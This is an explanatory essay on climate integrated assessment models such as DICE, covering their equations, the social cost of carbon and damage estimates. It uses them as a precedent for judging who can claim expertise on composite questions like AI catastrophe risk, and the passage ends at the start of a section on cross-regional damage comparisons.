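# Integrated assessment models of climate change as a precedent for expertise on AI risk

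## What is an integrated assessment model, and what would it mean to be an expert on the whole question?

An integrated assessment model (IAM) combines knowledge from two or more fields in one framework to answer a policy question. Most IAMs deal with climate change. They link the burning of fossil fuels to the carbon dioxide in the air, the carbon dioxide to warming, and in many cases the warming to its effects on people. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, built by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. One of its outputs is the social cost of carbon, which is the present money value of all the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The United States government has used such figures to weigh the costs and benefits of federal regulations.

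No single training covers everything a carbon price depends on. A climate scientist knows how much warming to expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide, an economist knows how output responds to prices and losses, and a philosopher has thought about what people alive now owe future generations. The builder of an IAM writes all three down as equations, connects them and calculates a price, but it isn't obvious what this makes the builder an expert in.

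### Composite and component questions

A composite question is one whose answer depends on facts or values from several fields. For example, "What should it cost to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide?" divides into these component questions: how long the carbon dioxide stays in the air, how much warming follows, what the warming does to harvests, coasts and health, what those losses are worth in money, and how much a loss in 2150 counts against a cost today. Most large policy questions are probably composite. Parson (1995), in *Integrated assessment and environmental policy making*, thought that research from a single field would rarely be enough to advise someone well on an important choice.

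It helps to divide the question into parts. *Expert Judgments*, a Penn State course page on structured ways of collecting specialists' opinions, includes among its best practices breaking complex judgements into simpler ones and separating technical judgements from value judgements as far as possible. But a single part can still require more than one kind of expertise. Nordhaus surveyed economists and natural scientists on what climate change would cost. For an extreme case, 6°C of warming by 2090, the natural scientists' estimates of the economic loss were 20 to 30 times those of conventional economists, according to *Integrated Assessment Modeling of Global Climate Change* (Schneider and Lane, 2005). The cost of 6°C is only one component of the carbon price, yet ecologists know more about what might collapse, economists know more about how people substitute one good for another, and neither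 group has observed such a world.

The question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe has the same shape. Its components include:

- capabilities: what AI systems will be able to do, and when;
- alignment: whether the systems will pursue the aims that their makers intend;
- deployment: who will use them, for what, and with how much control over anything important;
- response: what companies and governments will do when they see trouble;
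- values: what counts as a catastrophe, and how much risk of one the benefits of AI could justify.

A machine-learning researcher can help answer questions about capabilities and alignment, and a political scientist can help with deployment and response, but expertise in one of these subjects does not make someone an expert in the others.

Putting the components back together is a separate difficulty, because the answers depend on each other. In an invented example, one specialist gives a 10% chance that a powerful AI system will pursue aims its makers did not intend (A), and another gives a 10% chance that governments will fail to contain a dangerous technology (B). Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of both, which is right only if the events are independent. If a race between companies tends to produce careless training and weak oversight together, the chance of failed containment *given*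 a misaligned system might be 50%, which would make the joint chance 5%. The formula is $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$, and neither specialist's field is set up to provide $P(B \mid A)$.

Climate research has the same gap. The large climate models take scenarios of future emissions as given. In *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling*, Nordhaus (2011) points out that the scenarios behind one major round of climate projections were several years old, and that the models left out how warming would affect the economy and, through it, emissions. Nordhaus describes IAMs as meant to supply that link.

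### What counts as an IAM

Nordhaus defines integrated assessment models (IAMs) as "approaches that integrate knowledge from two or more domains into a single ...". Parson, a policy scholar then at Harvard, defines "assessment" and "integrated" separately. An assessment differs from pure research in its purpose, which is to present research findings to help someone with responsibilities judge possible actions or think about a problem. It is integrated if it makes a coherent whole out of information from more fields than good research in one discipline would normally use.

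Parson's definition of integrated assessment doesn't require equations, and Parson warns that people confuse it with integrated modelling. Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, named formal models and multidisciplinary expert panels as the two methods that dominated practice. A panel can agree on a paragraph that each member reads differently. This is harder to do in a model, because each field has to supply quantities that the next field can use, and Parson counts this forced consistency among modelling's great advantages. But forcing different kinds of knowledge into one formal model may misrepresent what the separate fields know, and the result may then depend as much on the algorithm as on anyone's understanding of the climate.

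Climate IAMs come in two classes, and most of the dispute concerns only one of them. A cost-benefit IAM puts a money value on climate damage and weighs it against the cost of cutting emissions. The three prominent examples are DICE, FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) and PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect). Researchers can use these models to calculate the "optimal" level of warming, at which further cuts would cost more than the damage they avoid. A detailed-process IAM takes a climate target as given and finds low-cost ways of reaching it, without pricing all the damage. Researchers might use one to find which mix of power stations, vehicles and land use would hold warming to 2°C at the lowest cost.

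The distinction matters for judging the critics. Bosetti (2021), in *Integrated Assessment Models for Climate Change*, complains that some critics raise an objection against all the models when it applies only to some. The most frequent objection is that nobody can confidently put a monetary value on the full effects of climate change. That is a serious problem for DICE, but it mostly doesn't apply to the detailed-process models, which rarely include the effects of climate change on the wider economy. The detailed-process models have other problems, though. For example, many of their low-warming scenarios rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technologies that other researchers doubt are practical.

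The two classes also suit different users. A cost-benefit IAM implies a single decision maker for the world, or at least for a nation, who chooses how far to cut emissions and how much to spend on adapting instead. Parson doubted that such a decision maker exists. Governments often choose a target first, for political reasons or because it is a round number, and then need to know how to meet it cheaply.

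### From energy models to a Nobel prize

Climate IAMs grew out of the energy models of the 1970s. In that decade, a group led by the economist Tjalling Koopmans compared several long-range models of energy demand and technology for the US National Academy of Sciences. The wider study identified climate change as a key long-term issue, but Nordhaus notes that none of the models explicitly included carbon dioxide emissions.

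Nordhaus was adding them at about the same time. The resulting model tracked carbon through seven reservoirs, from the lower atmosphere to the deep ocean, and calculated the cheapest way to keep its concentration in the air under a fixed limit. The model had no damage function, the equation that converts warming into lost economic output, because nobody had yet produced aggregate estimates of the damage. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Growth, Technological Change, and Climate Change* (2018) describes this model as a precursor of DICE. Its purpose was closer to that of today's detailed-process IAMs.

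DICE, from around 1990, added the damage function and put all the parts inside a model of a growing economy. Modellers could then ask how much warming to accept as well as how to stay under a limit. PAGE and FUND followed during the 1990s, and by 2011 the modellers' consortium listed 42 organisations.

Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics "for integrating climate change into long-run macroeconomic analysis". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release, *Integrating innovation and climate with economic growth* (2018), credits him with creating the first integrated assessment model in the mid-1990s. Nordhaus's own account dates his model, DICE, several years earlier. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a complete model, since Parson traces climate IAMs back to IMAGE, a Dutch model from 1989.

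By the time of the prize, Nordhaus was drawing policy conclusions from DICE, including that the world should aim for about 3.5°C of warming in 2100, far above the targets governments had adopted in Paris. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, by Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, reports that the committee honoured the method of integrated assessment and not the specific policy recommendations that follow from DICE's standard settings. The contrast with policy recommendations is the paper's paraphrase. In its background paper, the committee wrote that the prize "rewards the design of models and methods" and that the research does "not provide final answers". The press release calls the contributions "methodological". The committee was more definite about ethics, writing that moral values may have to complement scientific measurement and that a model can "translate different value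 judgments into different paths for policy". The prize therefore certifies Nordhaus as an expert maker of models but leaves open whether he is an expert on how warm the world should get.

### Three tests of expertise

Philosophers have tried to say what an expert is without relying on reputation. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes objective experts from reputational ones, whom people widely believe to be experts, rightly or not. An objective expert holds more true beliefs about a domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Someone could meet that condition while knowing little if the public were badly misinformed, so Goldman also requires the expert to have a substantial body of truths and be able to use them to reach true answers to *new* questions in the domain.

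Goldman's main concern is how an outsider could tell who is an expert. A juror who did not see a crime can compare two eyewitnesses by finding out whether each was at the scene and how well they see. One obvious check on intellectual experts is their track record of being right or helpful, which 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018) lists as one of several signs of expertise.

Three tests follow for anybody who claims expertise on a composite question:

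1. Accuracy. The person answers the question better than outsiders do.
2. Demonstration. Somebody other than the person can show that this is so.
3. Responsiveness. The person's answers move when the evidence moves, and stay put when it doesn't.

All three are hard to meet for a carbon price. Accuracy requires a correct answer, and part of this answer is ethical. An expert could instead make a conditional claim, stating what the price should be if future people count for a given amount. The committee seems to have had this in mind in its remark about translating value judgements. A conditional claim can be correct, but it answers a smaller question than the one the government asked.

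Expertise on the whole question is hard to demonstrate because nobody can check a projection for 2100 until then, and nobody will ever observe the social cost of carbon. Modellers can check separate parts of a model against historical data and make sure that the parts agree with each other. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concedes that consistency does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

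The social cost of carbon in Nordhaus's models rose from $5 to $31 a tonne over 25 years of revisions, a change he called "unsettling". Some of the rise came from new science, such as evidence that the oceans absorb less carbon than earlier versions assumed, and that responsiveness counts in the modeller's favour. But the figure also changes a lot when the modeller picks a different discount rate, the yearly rate at which the model reduces the value of future costs and benefits. The modeller can change that rate without any new observations.

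The tests give very different results depending on the domain. Someone who has worked with DICE for years can say what happens to the carbon price if the oceans absorb less carbon, and anyone with the spreadsheet can check the answer the same afternoon, so expertise on the model passes the tests easily. Expertise on the question is knowledge of what a tonne of carbon dioxide really does and what should be done about it, and skill with the spreadsheet is at best indirect evidence of that. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* explains Goldman's related notion of "weak expertise", which is expertise on the literature within a field. Someone can know the whole literature without being a good judge of which parts are true.

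Even the easy check may fail with larger models. Nordhaus describes one, IGEM, with about 4,000 variables to solve for in each year and 40,000 lines of code. It is proprietary, its main developer considers it too complicated for outsiders to modify, and no other institution has taken it over. The experts on IGEM are the people who made it, and others have to take their word for much of it.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory from interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it. People with interactional expertise can't do the work themselves but can discuss it competently with those who do. Someone who builds an IAM typically has contributory expertise in one field, often economics, and needs at least interactional expertise in the others to know which simplifications specialists such as climate scientists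 would accept.

There may also be contributory expertise in joining fields together. Parson expected most of the intellectual contribution of integrated assessment to come "at the joints" between fields, and listed skills that might carry over from one problem to another: matching coarse information to fine, tracing uncertainty through a chain of models, combining findings that deserve different degrees of confidence, and drawing out expert judgement. Parson also found that the field had no shared standards of best practice, and left open whether such general skills exist. If they do, a good modeller of climate policy would have something to offer on AI risk even while knowing little about AI; otherwise, people must start almost from nothing on each new composite question.

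### Four positions on the models

Nordhaus treats cost-benefit IAMs as tools for projection and optimisation that, given the best available settings, find the best policy. Many modellers take the more modest view that IAMs are useful only for insight into which assumptions matter and which uncertainties most deserve research, and that nobody should take the numbers as forecasts. Parson thought this modesty could go too far, since anyone who compares two policies has to predict, at least conditionally, what each would do. The economist Robert Pindyck holds that the models are close to useless for policy, because their makers choose the inputs that drive the results.

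The remaining position is that researchers can repair the models one module at a time, replacing a part such as the carbon cycle or the damage function with a better version. Hänsel and colleagues did this to DICE. A newer carbon cycle and recalibrated temperature equations lowered the optimal warming in 2100 from 3.5°C to just under 3°C, and a newer estimate of damages lowered it to 2.2°C. They then replaced Nordhaus's discounting choices with those of 173 surveyed experts and took the median of the resulting paths, which gave 2.0°C, within reach of the Paris targets that Nordhaus had judged too strict or unattainable. The exercise shows that specialists can correct an IAM one piece at a time, and that their corrections can overturn its best-known recommendation. But they kept the form of DICE's damage function and its rule for adding up welfare across generations, and changed only the numbers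 inside them, so the exercise tests less of the model than it might seem to.

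## How does DICE turn a tonne of carbon dioxide into a dollar figure?

DICE represents the world as one economy with one climate and simulates both in five-year steps. To price a tonne of carbon dioxide, a modeller in effect adds one tonne to a single year's emissions, calculates how that tonne changes the climate and economic output over several centuries, and converts the lost consumption into its dollar value in the year of the emission.

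The current version, DICE-2023, is a revision by Nordhaus and Lint Barrage, an economist at ETH Zurich. They presented a test version in a working paper, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), which gives many of the parameter values beside the equations. They published a revised version in PNAS under the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024). Most of the equations are the same, but the discounting and the assumed path of current policy differ, so the two versions give different prices.

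### Output and emissions

DICE has a single good, which people can consume or invest. Nordhaus explains this with an economy that grows only corn, which people can eat now or store to make up for harvests that climate change will spoil. In the full model, "corn" stands for everything people value, including health and the natural environment as far as anyone has priced them. A dollar in DICE is therefore a claim on a standard bundle of goods and services, and not really money.

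The equation for output is a standard one from the economics of growth:

$$Q = (1 - B)(1 - D) \times A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$$

*K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *L* is population. *A* is productivity, which is whatever lets an economy produce more from the same capital and people. *D* is the share of output lost to climate damage, and *B* is the share spent on cutting emissions. With these exponents, doubling capital alone would raise output by 23%, and doubling population alone would raise it by 62%.

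Population starts at 7.75 billion in 2020 and approaches 10.8 billion, following United Nations projections. In the working paper, productivity grows by about 9% over the first five years and more slowly after that. The modellers set both paths in advance, so nothing that happens to the climate in the model can change them.

Emissions depend on output:

$$E = (\sigma \times \text{output} + \text{land emissions}) \times (1 - \mu)$$

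Here σ is carbon intensity, which starts at 0.291 tonnes of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output and at first falls by 1.5% a year as technology improves. Land use, mainly deforestation, initially adds 5.9 billion tonnes a year. The control rate, μ, is the share of emissions that policy prevents, which Barrage and Nordhaus put at 5% in 2020. The working paper's numbers imply an output of about $136 trillion for that year, so industry would emit 39.6 billion tonnes without any policy. Adding land use emissions and subtracting 5% of the total gives 43.2 billion tonnes.

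In DICE-2023, methane and the other gases that policy can reduce have their own equation, with the same control rate. In earlier versions, policy could reduce only industrial carbon dioxide.

### From emissions to warming

The carbon cycle comes from FAIR, a small climate model by Millar and colleagues. It divides each period's carbon among four reservoirs, which empty at different speeds:

$$R_i(t+1) - R_i(t) = \xi_i E(t) - \frac{R_i(t)}{\alpha(t)\,\tau_i}$$

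Reservoir *i* receives a share ξ of the new carbon and loses what it holds at a rate set by its time constant τ. The four reservoirs together hold the extra carbon in the air since 1765. They are a convenient way of fitting a curve. Some have names such as "permanent", but they don't correspond to any real place in the ocean or forests, and their contents can be negative.

The factor α represents saturation. It rises as the land and oceans take up more carbon and as the planet warms, and a higher α makes every reservoir empty more slowly. In each period the model finds α by solving an equation for how much of a pulse of carbon stays in the air over the next 100 years. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of large carbon-cycle models, in which 30% of a 100-billion-tonne pulse of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a 5,000-billion-tonne pulse. Earlier versions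 of DICE did not include saturation. The new module matches the historical record and small pulses closely, but it does poorly on the largest pulse.

More carbon in the air traps more heat. Climate scientists measure this as radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre:

$$F = 3.93 \times \log_2\left(\frac{M}{588}\right) + F_{\text{other}}$$

*M* is the carbon in the air, in billions of tonnes, 588 is its preindustrial level, and the last term covers other gases and influences. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the carbon adds the same 3.93 watts. A 50% increase, roughly the rise that had occurred by 2020, adds 2.3 watts.

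Forcing then warms two "boxes":

$$T_i(t+5) = T_i(t)\,e^{-5/d_i} + q_i\,F(t+5)\left(1 - e^{-5/d_i}\right)$$

In this equation *t* is in years. The upper-ocean box has *q* = 0.44 and responds quickly, with a time constant *d* of 4.07 years. The deep-ocean box has *q* = 0.324 and a time constant of 236 years. Total warming is the sum of the two. If the carbon in the air suddenly doubled and stayed there, the equations would give about 1.6°C of warming after ten years, 2.2°C after a century and 3.0°C eventually. Barrage and Nordhaus set the 3.0°C figure to match the centre of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s range.

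### Damage and the cost of avoiding it

The damage function is the shortest equation in the model:

$$D = 0.003467 \times T^2$$

Warming of 2°C therefore costs 1.4% of output in the year it occurs, 3°C costs 3.1% and 4.5°C costs 7.0%. Barrage and Nordhaus based the coefficient on a survey of published estimates, to which they added a study of tipping points and an allowance of their own. They warn that the function is not well suited to warming above 4°C.

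Because the function squares the temperature, extra warming does more harm the warmer the world already is. An extra tenth of a degree costs about 0.07% of output in a world that is 1°C warmer, and 0.21% in one that is 3°C warmer. So even before discounting, the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide in DICE depends on what everyone else emits.

Cutting emissions has a cost too:

$$B = \theta(t) \times \mu^{2.6}$$

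In 2020, θ is 0.109, so preventing all emissions that year would cost about 11% of output, but preventing half would cost only 1.8%. The cost of preventing all emissions falls to 2.7% of output by 2100. The value of θ comes from the price of a "backstop", a set of technologies that could replace all fossil fuels. Barrage and Nordhaus take this price to be $515 a tonne in 2050, the median in a comparison of detailed-process IAMs, so the abatement module of DICE in effect summarises results from that other class of model.

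The equation also gives the cost of preventing the last tonne, which is the backstop price times μ to the power 1.6. At a control rate of 39% in 2050, this is about $115, the carbon price Barrage and Nordhaus report for their optimal policy that year.

### Adding up welfare

The remaining equation ranks the possible futures:

$$W = \sum_t L(t) \times \frac{c(t)^{1-\varphi}}{1-\varphi} \times \Pi(t)$$

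*W* is total welfare, *c* is consumption per person and Π is a discount factor that shrinks with time. The elasticity of marginal utility, φ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The working paper uses 1.5, so an extra dollar is worth 35% as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The pure rate of time preference is the part of discounting that gives future well-being less weight only because it comes later. The paper sets it at 1% a year, so well-being a hundred years from now counts for 37% as much as the same amount today. Barrage and Nordhaus chose the two values together to match market interest rates.

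The published version adjusts the discount factor for risk. One adjustment lowers the rate for distant years because future consumption growth is uncertain. Another raises the rate according to the "climate beta", which measures how much the returns on climate investments rise and fall with the rest of the economy. Barrage and Nordhaus set the beta at one half, so they add half of a 5% risk premium to a risk-free return of 2% a year, which gives a near-term rate of 4.5%. They admit that the evidence for this beta is thin.

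The model is now complete, and its parts come from very different places:

| Step | Main fields | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Economics, demography | Measured at the start, then projected |
| Emissions | Energy and land-use research | Measured at the start, then projected |
| Carbon cycle | Earth science | Fitted, using the structure of FAIR |
| Radiative forcing | Atmospheric physics | Fitted to measurements and climate models |
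| Temperature | Climate physics | Fitted to the centre of the IPCC's ranges |
| Damage | Economics, with results from many sciences | Fitted to studies, plus a judgement; the squared form is an assumption |
| Abatement cost | Engineering, energy economics | Fitted to detailed-process IAMs |
| Welfare | Economics, ethics | Chosen, with market returns as a guide |

DICE's starting values for 2020 come mostly from measurements, but the equations that take the model to 2100 and beyond contain values that researchers fitted, projected or chose. The working paper acknowledges that many of the projections rest on "very thin evidence", because a climate model has to run for a century or more, while most economic models run for a few years or decades.

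### What the optimiser does

Two choices remain for every period: how much output to invest and what share of emissions to prevent. An optimiser, a standard program for such problems, searches for the values that make *W* as large as possible. It starts from a guess, calculates how a small change in each choice would affect *W*, adjusts all the choices to increase *W*, and repeats this until no small change increases it further. A better solution could exist far from the one it reaches, though Barrage and Nordhaus say that years of use have not suggested one. Running eleven 500-year scenarios takes 12 seconds on a good desktop computer.

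*The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* explains that, at the optimum, preventing one more tonne should cost exactly as much as the damage it avoids. If preventing a tonne cost $80 and avoided $100 of damage, doing so would raise welfare, so the model would not yet be at the optimum. The published figures differ slightly, with a carbon price of $115 in 2050 and a social cost of carbon of $125, probably because a single control rate covers both carbon dioxide and the other gases.

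The optimum rests on idealised assumptions. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, which uses the 2013 version of DICE, points out that the calculation assumes perfect foresight, meaning that whoever chooses the policy knows in advance what climate damage and future technology will cost. DICE-2023 also assumes that every country takes part from 2025 with the same carbon price, an assumption that Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call "highly optimistic". The model adds some realism by limiting how fast the control rate can rise, to at most 12 percentage points every five years.

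Modellers can also fix the policy in advance. In the "baseline" run, they start with a carbon price of $6 a tonne, their estimate of the current world average, and let it rise slowly. The run projects what would happen if governments did little more than they do now.

### Defining the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the welfare lost through one more tonne of emissions, divided by the welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption in the same year. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, writes it in essentially this form:

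$$SCC_t = -\frac{\partial W / \partial E_t}{\partial W / \partial C_t}$$

*C* is total world consumption. The minus sign makes the price positive, since extra emissions reduce welfare. *W* is measured in units of welfare, which nobody can observe or spend. Both the numerator and the denominator contain these units, so dividing cancels them and leaves dollars per tonne.

Substituting the welfare equation shows what goes into the price. Suppose that a tonne emitted in year *t* reduces world consumption in a later year *s* by an amount *x*(*s*). The SCC is then

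$$SCC_t = \sum_{s \geq t} x(s) \times \frac{\Pi(s)}{\Pi(t)} \times \left(\frac{c(s)}{c(t)}\right)^{-\varphi}$$

The term *x*(*s*) depends on the physics and the damage function. The rest of the formula converts a dollar lost in year *s* into dollars of year *t*. The loss counts for less because it comes later, and for less still if people in year *s* are richer. These two reductions make up the discount rate, which averages 3.9% a year from 2020 to 2100 in the working paper.

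In practice, the SCC is calculated from the optimiser's output, without running the model again with an extra tonne. The optimiser produces a "shadow price" for each equation, the amount by which the best attainable welfare would change if one more unit were added to that equation. The SCC is a ratio of two shadow prices. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which describes the 2016 version, uses those of the equations for emissions and for capital. Capital can stand in for consumption because output can go to either, and at the optimum an extra dollar is worth the same in both uses.

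### The results

The table gives the main results of the two versions. Prices are in 2019 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The rows with a fixed discount rate use the best policy for that rate.

| Result | Working paper (2023) | Published version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100, current policy | 3.8°C | 3.6°C |
| Warming in 2100, optimal policy | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |
| SCC, current policy | $61 | $66 |
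| SCC, optimal policy | $53 | $50 |
| SCC, 5% discount rate | $33 | $32 |
| SCC, 4% discount rate | $51 | $49 |
| SCC, 3% discount rate | $87 | $87 |
| SCC, 2% discount rate | $170 | $176 |
| SCC, 1% discount rate | $429 | $485 |

Where the versions differ, the published figures are better to use. Part of the fall in projected warming under current policy comes from a changed assumption about the carbon price, not from new findings about the climate. The baseline carbon price grows by 1% a year in the working paper and by 2.5% in the published version, which raises the share of emissions that current policy prevents by 2100 from 10% to 22%.

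The optimal warming of 2.6°C is well below the 3.5°C of the previous version, partly because the damage coefficient has nearly doubled. But the model gives little reason to insist on 2.6°C. Barrage and Nordhaus calculate that, over the whole future, the optimal policy is worth about $120 trillion more than current policy, and staying below 2°C is worth about $107 trillion more. The difference between these two policies is about 0.2% of the present value of all consumption. A government that wanted some protection against damage missing from the equations could therefore aim for 2°C and, by the model's estimates, give up very little.

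The SCC is much more sensitive. Cutting the discount rate from 5% to 1% multiplies it by 15, and replacing the damage function with one about three times as steep raises it from $50 to $124. Barrage and Nordhaus were surprised that their figures were close to those of other recent models at the same discount rate. For example, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* presents a separate model, GIVE, with an average SCC of $185 at a near-term discount rate of 2%, compared with $176 in DICE. However, GIVE's range is $44 to $413, so both models could be far off even though their averages are close.

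### A calculation by hand

A simplified calculation comes close to the model's answer. Suppose world output is $150 trillion a year, roughly the 2020 figure after five years of 2% growth, and warming is 2°C. Suppose also that each billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.00045°C, immediately and permanently. DICE behaves similarly. In the working paper's baseline, the world emits roughly 5,400 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2100 and warms by 2.55°C, or 0.00047°C per billion tonnes, including some warming from other gases.

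DICE's damage function sets the share of output lost at 0.003467 times the square of warming. At 2 degrees of warming, damage therefore rises at a rate of 2 × 0.003467 × 2, or about 1.39% of output per degree. With output of $150 trillion a year, that is $2.08 trillion a year per degree. A billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 0.00045 of a degree of warming, so it does about $940 million of damage a year, or about $0.94 per tonne.

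Damage in DICE is a share of output, so this amount grows as the economy does. If output grows by 2% a year for ever, and *r* is the discount rate, the present value of the whole stream in dollars is

$$SCC \approx \frac{0.94}{r - 0.02}$$

At a discount rate of 3%, this shortcut gives $94, while the published model and the working paper both give $87. At 4%, the shortcut gives $47, the published model $49 and the working paper $51. At 5%, the shortcut gives $31 and the published model $32.

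Some of this agreement is luck. The shortcut's estimate of yearly damage starts too high, because in 2020 the economy was smaller than $150 trillion and warming was only 1.25°C, which would make the damage about $0.53 a tonne. By 2100 the estimate is too low, at $4.60 a tonne, whereas the working paper's output of $774 trillion for that year, with 2.6°C of warming, would make it about $6.30. Over the following centuries it becomes too high again, because growth slows in DICE but not in the shortcut. The shortcut also leaves out the delay before the deep ocean warms, the effect of damage on investment, and the stricter policy and cooler world that result from a lower discount rate.

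These errors mostly cancel at discount rates of 3% and above, but not at lower rates. At 2.5% the shortcut gives $187, which is more than the model's figure for 2%, and at 2% the formula divides by zero. Low rates cause trouble because they give more weight to distant damage. Damage after 2100 makes up about a fifth of the shortcut's total at 4% and about two thirds at 2.5%, so at the lower rate the answer depends mainly on an economy that nobody can observe.

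Still, the hand calculation shows that the SCC depends mainly on the damage coefficient, the warming per tonne, the size and growth of the economy, and the discount rate. Doubling the damage coefficient, for example, doubles the hand-calculated SCC. We need the full model to work out the timing and to check that the temperature, the policy and the size of the economy are consistent with one another.

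### What the equations provide

Writing all this down has some benefits whether or not the inputs are right. It forces people to be consistent, which Parson valued, starting with their units. Climate scientists often count tonnes of carbon, while economists usually price tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide weighs 44/12 as much as the carbon in it, so, as Scheidegger notes, a price per tonne of carbon has to be divided by that factor to get the price per tonne of carbon dioxide. Two specialists talking about "a tonne" could otherwise be wrong by a factor of almost four without noticing.

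The equations also make assumptions visible, sometimes more reliably than the text around them. The working paper describes the box with a time constant of 236 years as the surface and shallow ocean, and the one that responds within a few years as the deep ocean. A reader can tell from the time constants that these labels are swapped, and the published version has them right. A reader who doubts that warming under current policy would cost 4.4% of output in 2100 can check the figure by squaring the warming of 3.55°C and multiplying by 0.003467. Any remaining disagreement is then about the coefficient or about the choice to square the warming.

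Explicit projections can also be checked against what happened. Barrage and Nordhaus compared the original 1992 model's projections for 2015 with the outcome. The model projected warming of 1.17°C, against 1.15°C in the current data, and was nearly as close on the concentration of carbon dioxide. Its projection for industrial emissions was about 16% too high. They call its record on output "a complete disaster", with $42 trillion projected against an actual $118 trillion. The gap arose partly because the two figures convert currencies differently and partly because economists in the 1980s expected much slower growth.

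Finally, other people can run the code. DICEModel.jl is a separate version of DICE-2023 written in the programming language Julia. According to its *DICE2023 (single region) Results* page, it reproduces the official emissions, temperatures, and SCC for 2025 and 2050 almost exactly. For 2020, the year of the headline figure, it gives an SCC of $9 under the optimal policy, while the official code gives $50. The page lists this as a problem that still needs checking. Because the later years match, the fault probably lies in how the Julia version handles the first period, and anyone can check by comparing the two programs line by line.

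Running the code is easier than changing it correctly. DICEModel.jl's *The DICEModel Module* warns that the official program uses some parameters to calculate others, so users often have to change several together. In its example, the official scenarios for different discount rates change several settings besides the pure rate of time preference, so a user who changes only that rate may not get the scenario they intended.

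## Where does the damage estimate come from?

The physics modules of DICE rest on well-tested theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of how warming affects an economy. Barrage and Nordhaus call damage "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics".

### How DICE-2023 reaches 3.12%

Barrage and Nordhaus arrived at their loss of 3.12% of world output at 3°C by adding three figures:

- 1.62% from a synthesis of published damage studies, up from 1.22% in the previous version;
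- 1% from a study of climate tipping points;
- 0.5% as a "judgmental adjustment" for other harms.

Published studies of ordinary damage therefore supply only about half of the total. Barrage and Nordhaus say these studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. They intend the adjustment to cover harms that nobody has reliably quantified, general uncertainty, and some research too recent for the synthesis. Those are good reasons to add something, but they don't explain why the adjustment is 0.5% rather than 0.2% or 2%. Since the social cost of carbon rises roughly in proportion to the damage coefficient, the adjustment accounts for about $8 of the published $50 a tonne. An adjustment of 2% would have raised the total to about $74 a tonne.

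The damage estimate also depends on the form of the damage function. The function uses only the current temperature, so 3°C of warming does the same yearly harm whether the world reaches it in 50 years or 500. The estimates behind the function cover only 1 to 4°C of warming, hence the warning against using it beyond that range. At 6°C it gives a loss of 12.5%. A cubic curve with the same 3.12% loss at 3°C would give 25%, and the two curves would be hard to distinguish using the scattered evidence at lower temperatures.

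### Adding up sectors

The oldest method is to estimate the loss in each part of the economy and add the losses up. Nordhaus did this for the United States in 1991, as Keen, Lenton and colleagues describe in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021). He estimated that 3% of national output came from sectors highly sensitive to climate, such as farming, and another 10% from moderately sensitive ones. He expected warming to leave the remaining 87%, including manufacturing, finance and government, almost untouched. The losses he could quantify came to 0.25% of income for 3°C of warming. He raised this to about 1% to allow for those he could not, a step he called "purely ad hoc", and had a hunch that the true figure was unlikely to exceed 2%. According to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*, he called the costs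 of climate change "terra incognita".

For DICE, Nordhaus then raised the estimate by a third, to 1.33% of world output, because poorer countries depend more on agriculture and have less capacity to adapt (Roughgarden and Schneider 1999, *Climate Change Policy*). About four fifths of the original damage estimate therefore came from adjustments. Nordhaus disclosed each adjustment, but the equation shows only the final coefficient.

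The damage estimate fell and then rose in later versions of DICE. The coefficients that Keen and colleagues list imply that the loss at 3°C fell from about 2.5% in the 2008 version to about 2% in 2018. Barrage and Nordhaus report that it nearly doubled in DICE-2023, but by these figures it rose by only about half.

Keen and colleagues argue that the sector method confuses climate with weather. Indoor work still needs power, materials and staff, and a factory can flood or burn. Yet 11 of the 18 studies behind a 2014 IPCC survey of total damage used the method, and the same IPCC chapter described manufacturing and services as "not really exposed to climate change". This criticism weakens the 1991 calculation most, because newer sector studies also count deaths, crime, coastal storms and lost working time.

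However, any effect that nobody has studied enters the sum as zero. *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks* (Rising, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) cites a literature search that found 467 pathways by which climate hazards have recently affected health, food, water, infrastructure, security and the economy. It also finds that the cost-benefit IAMs still draw, directly or indirectly, on impact research from the 1990s. Some refinements lower the total, because models in which prices and trade adjust to the losses usually give a smaller figure than simple addition does.

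### Comparing warm places with cool ones

Another approach is to fit a curve relating temperature to income across regions today, then use it to predict how incomes would change if every region warmed. Because people in hot places have had centuries to adapt, the comparison includes adaptations that a sector study might miss.

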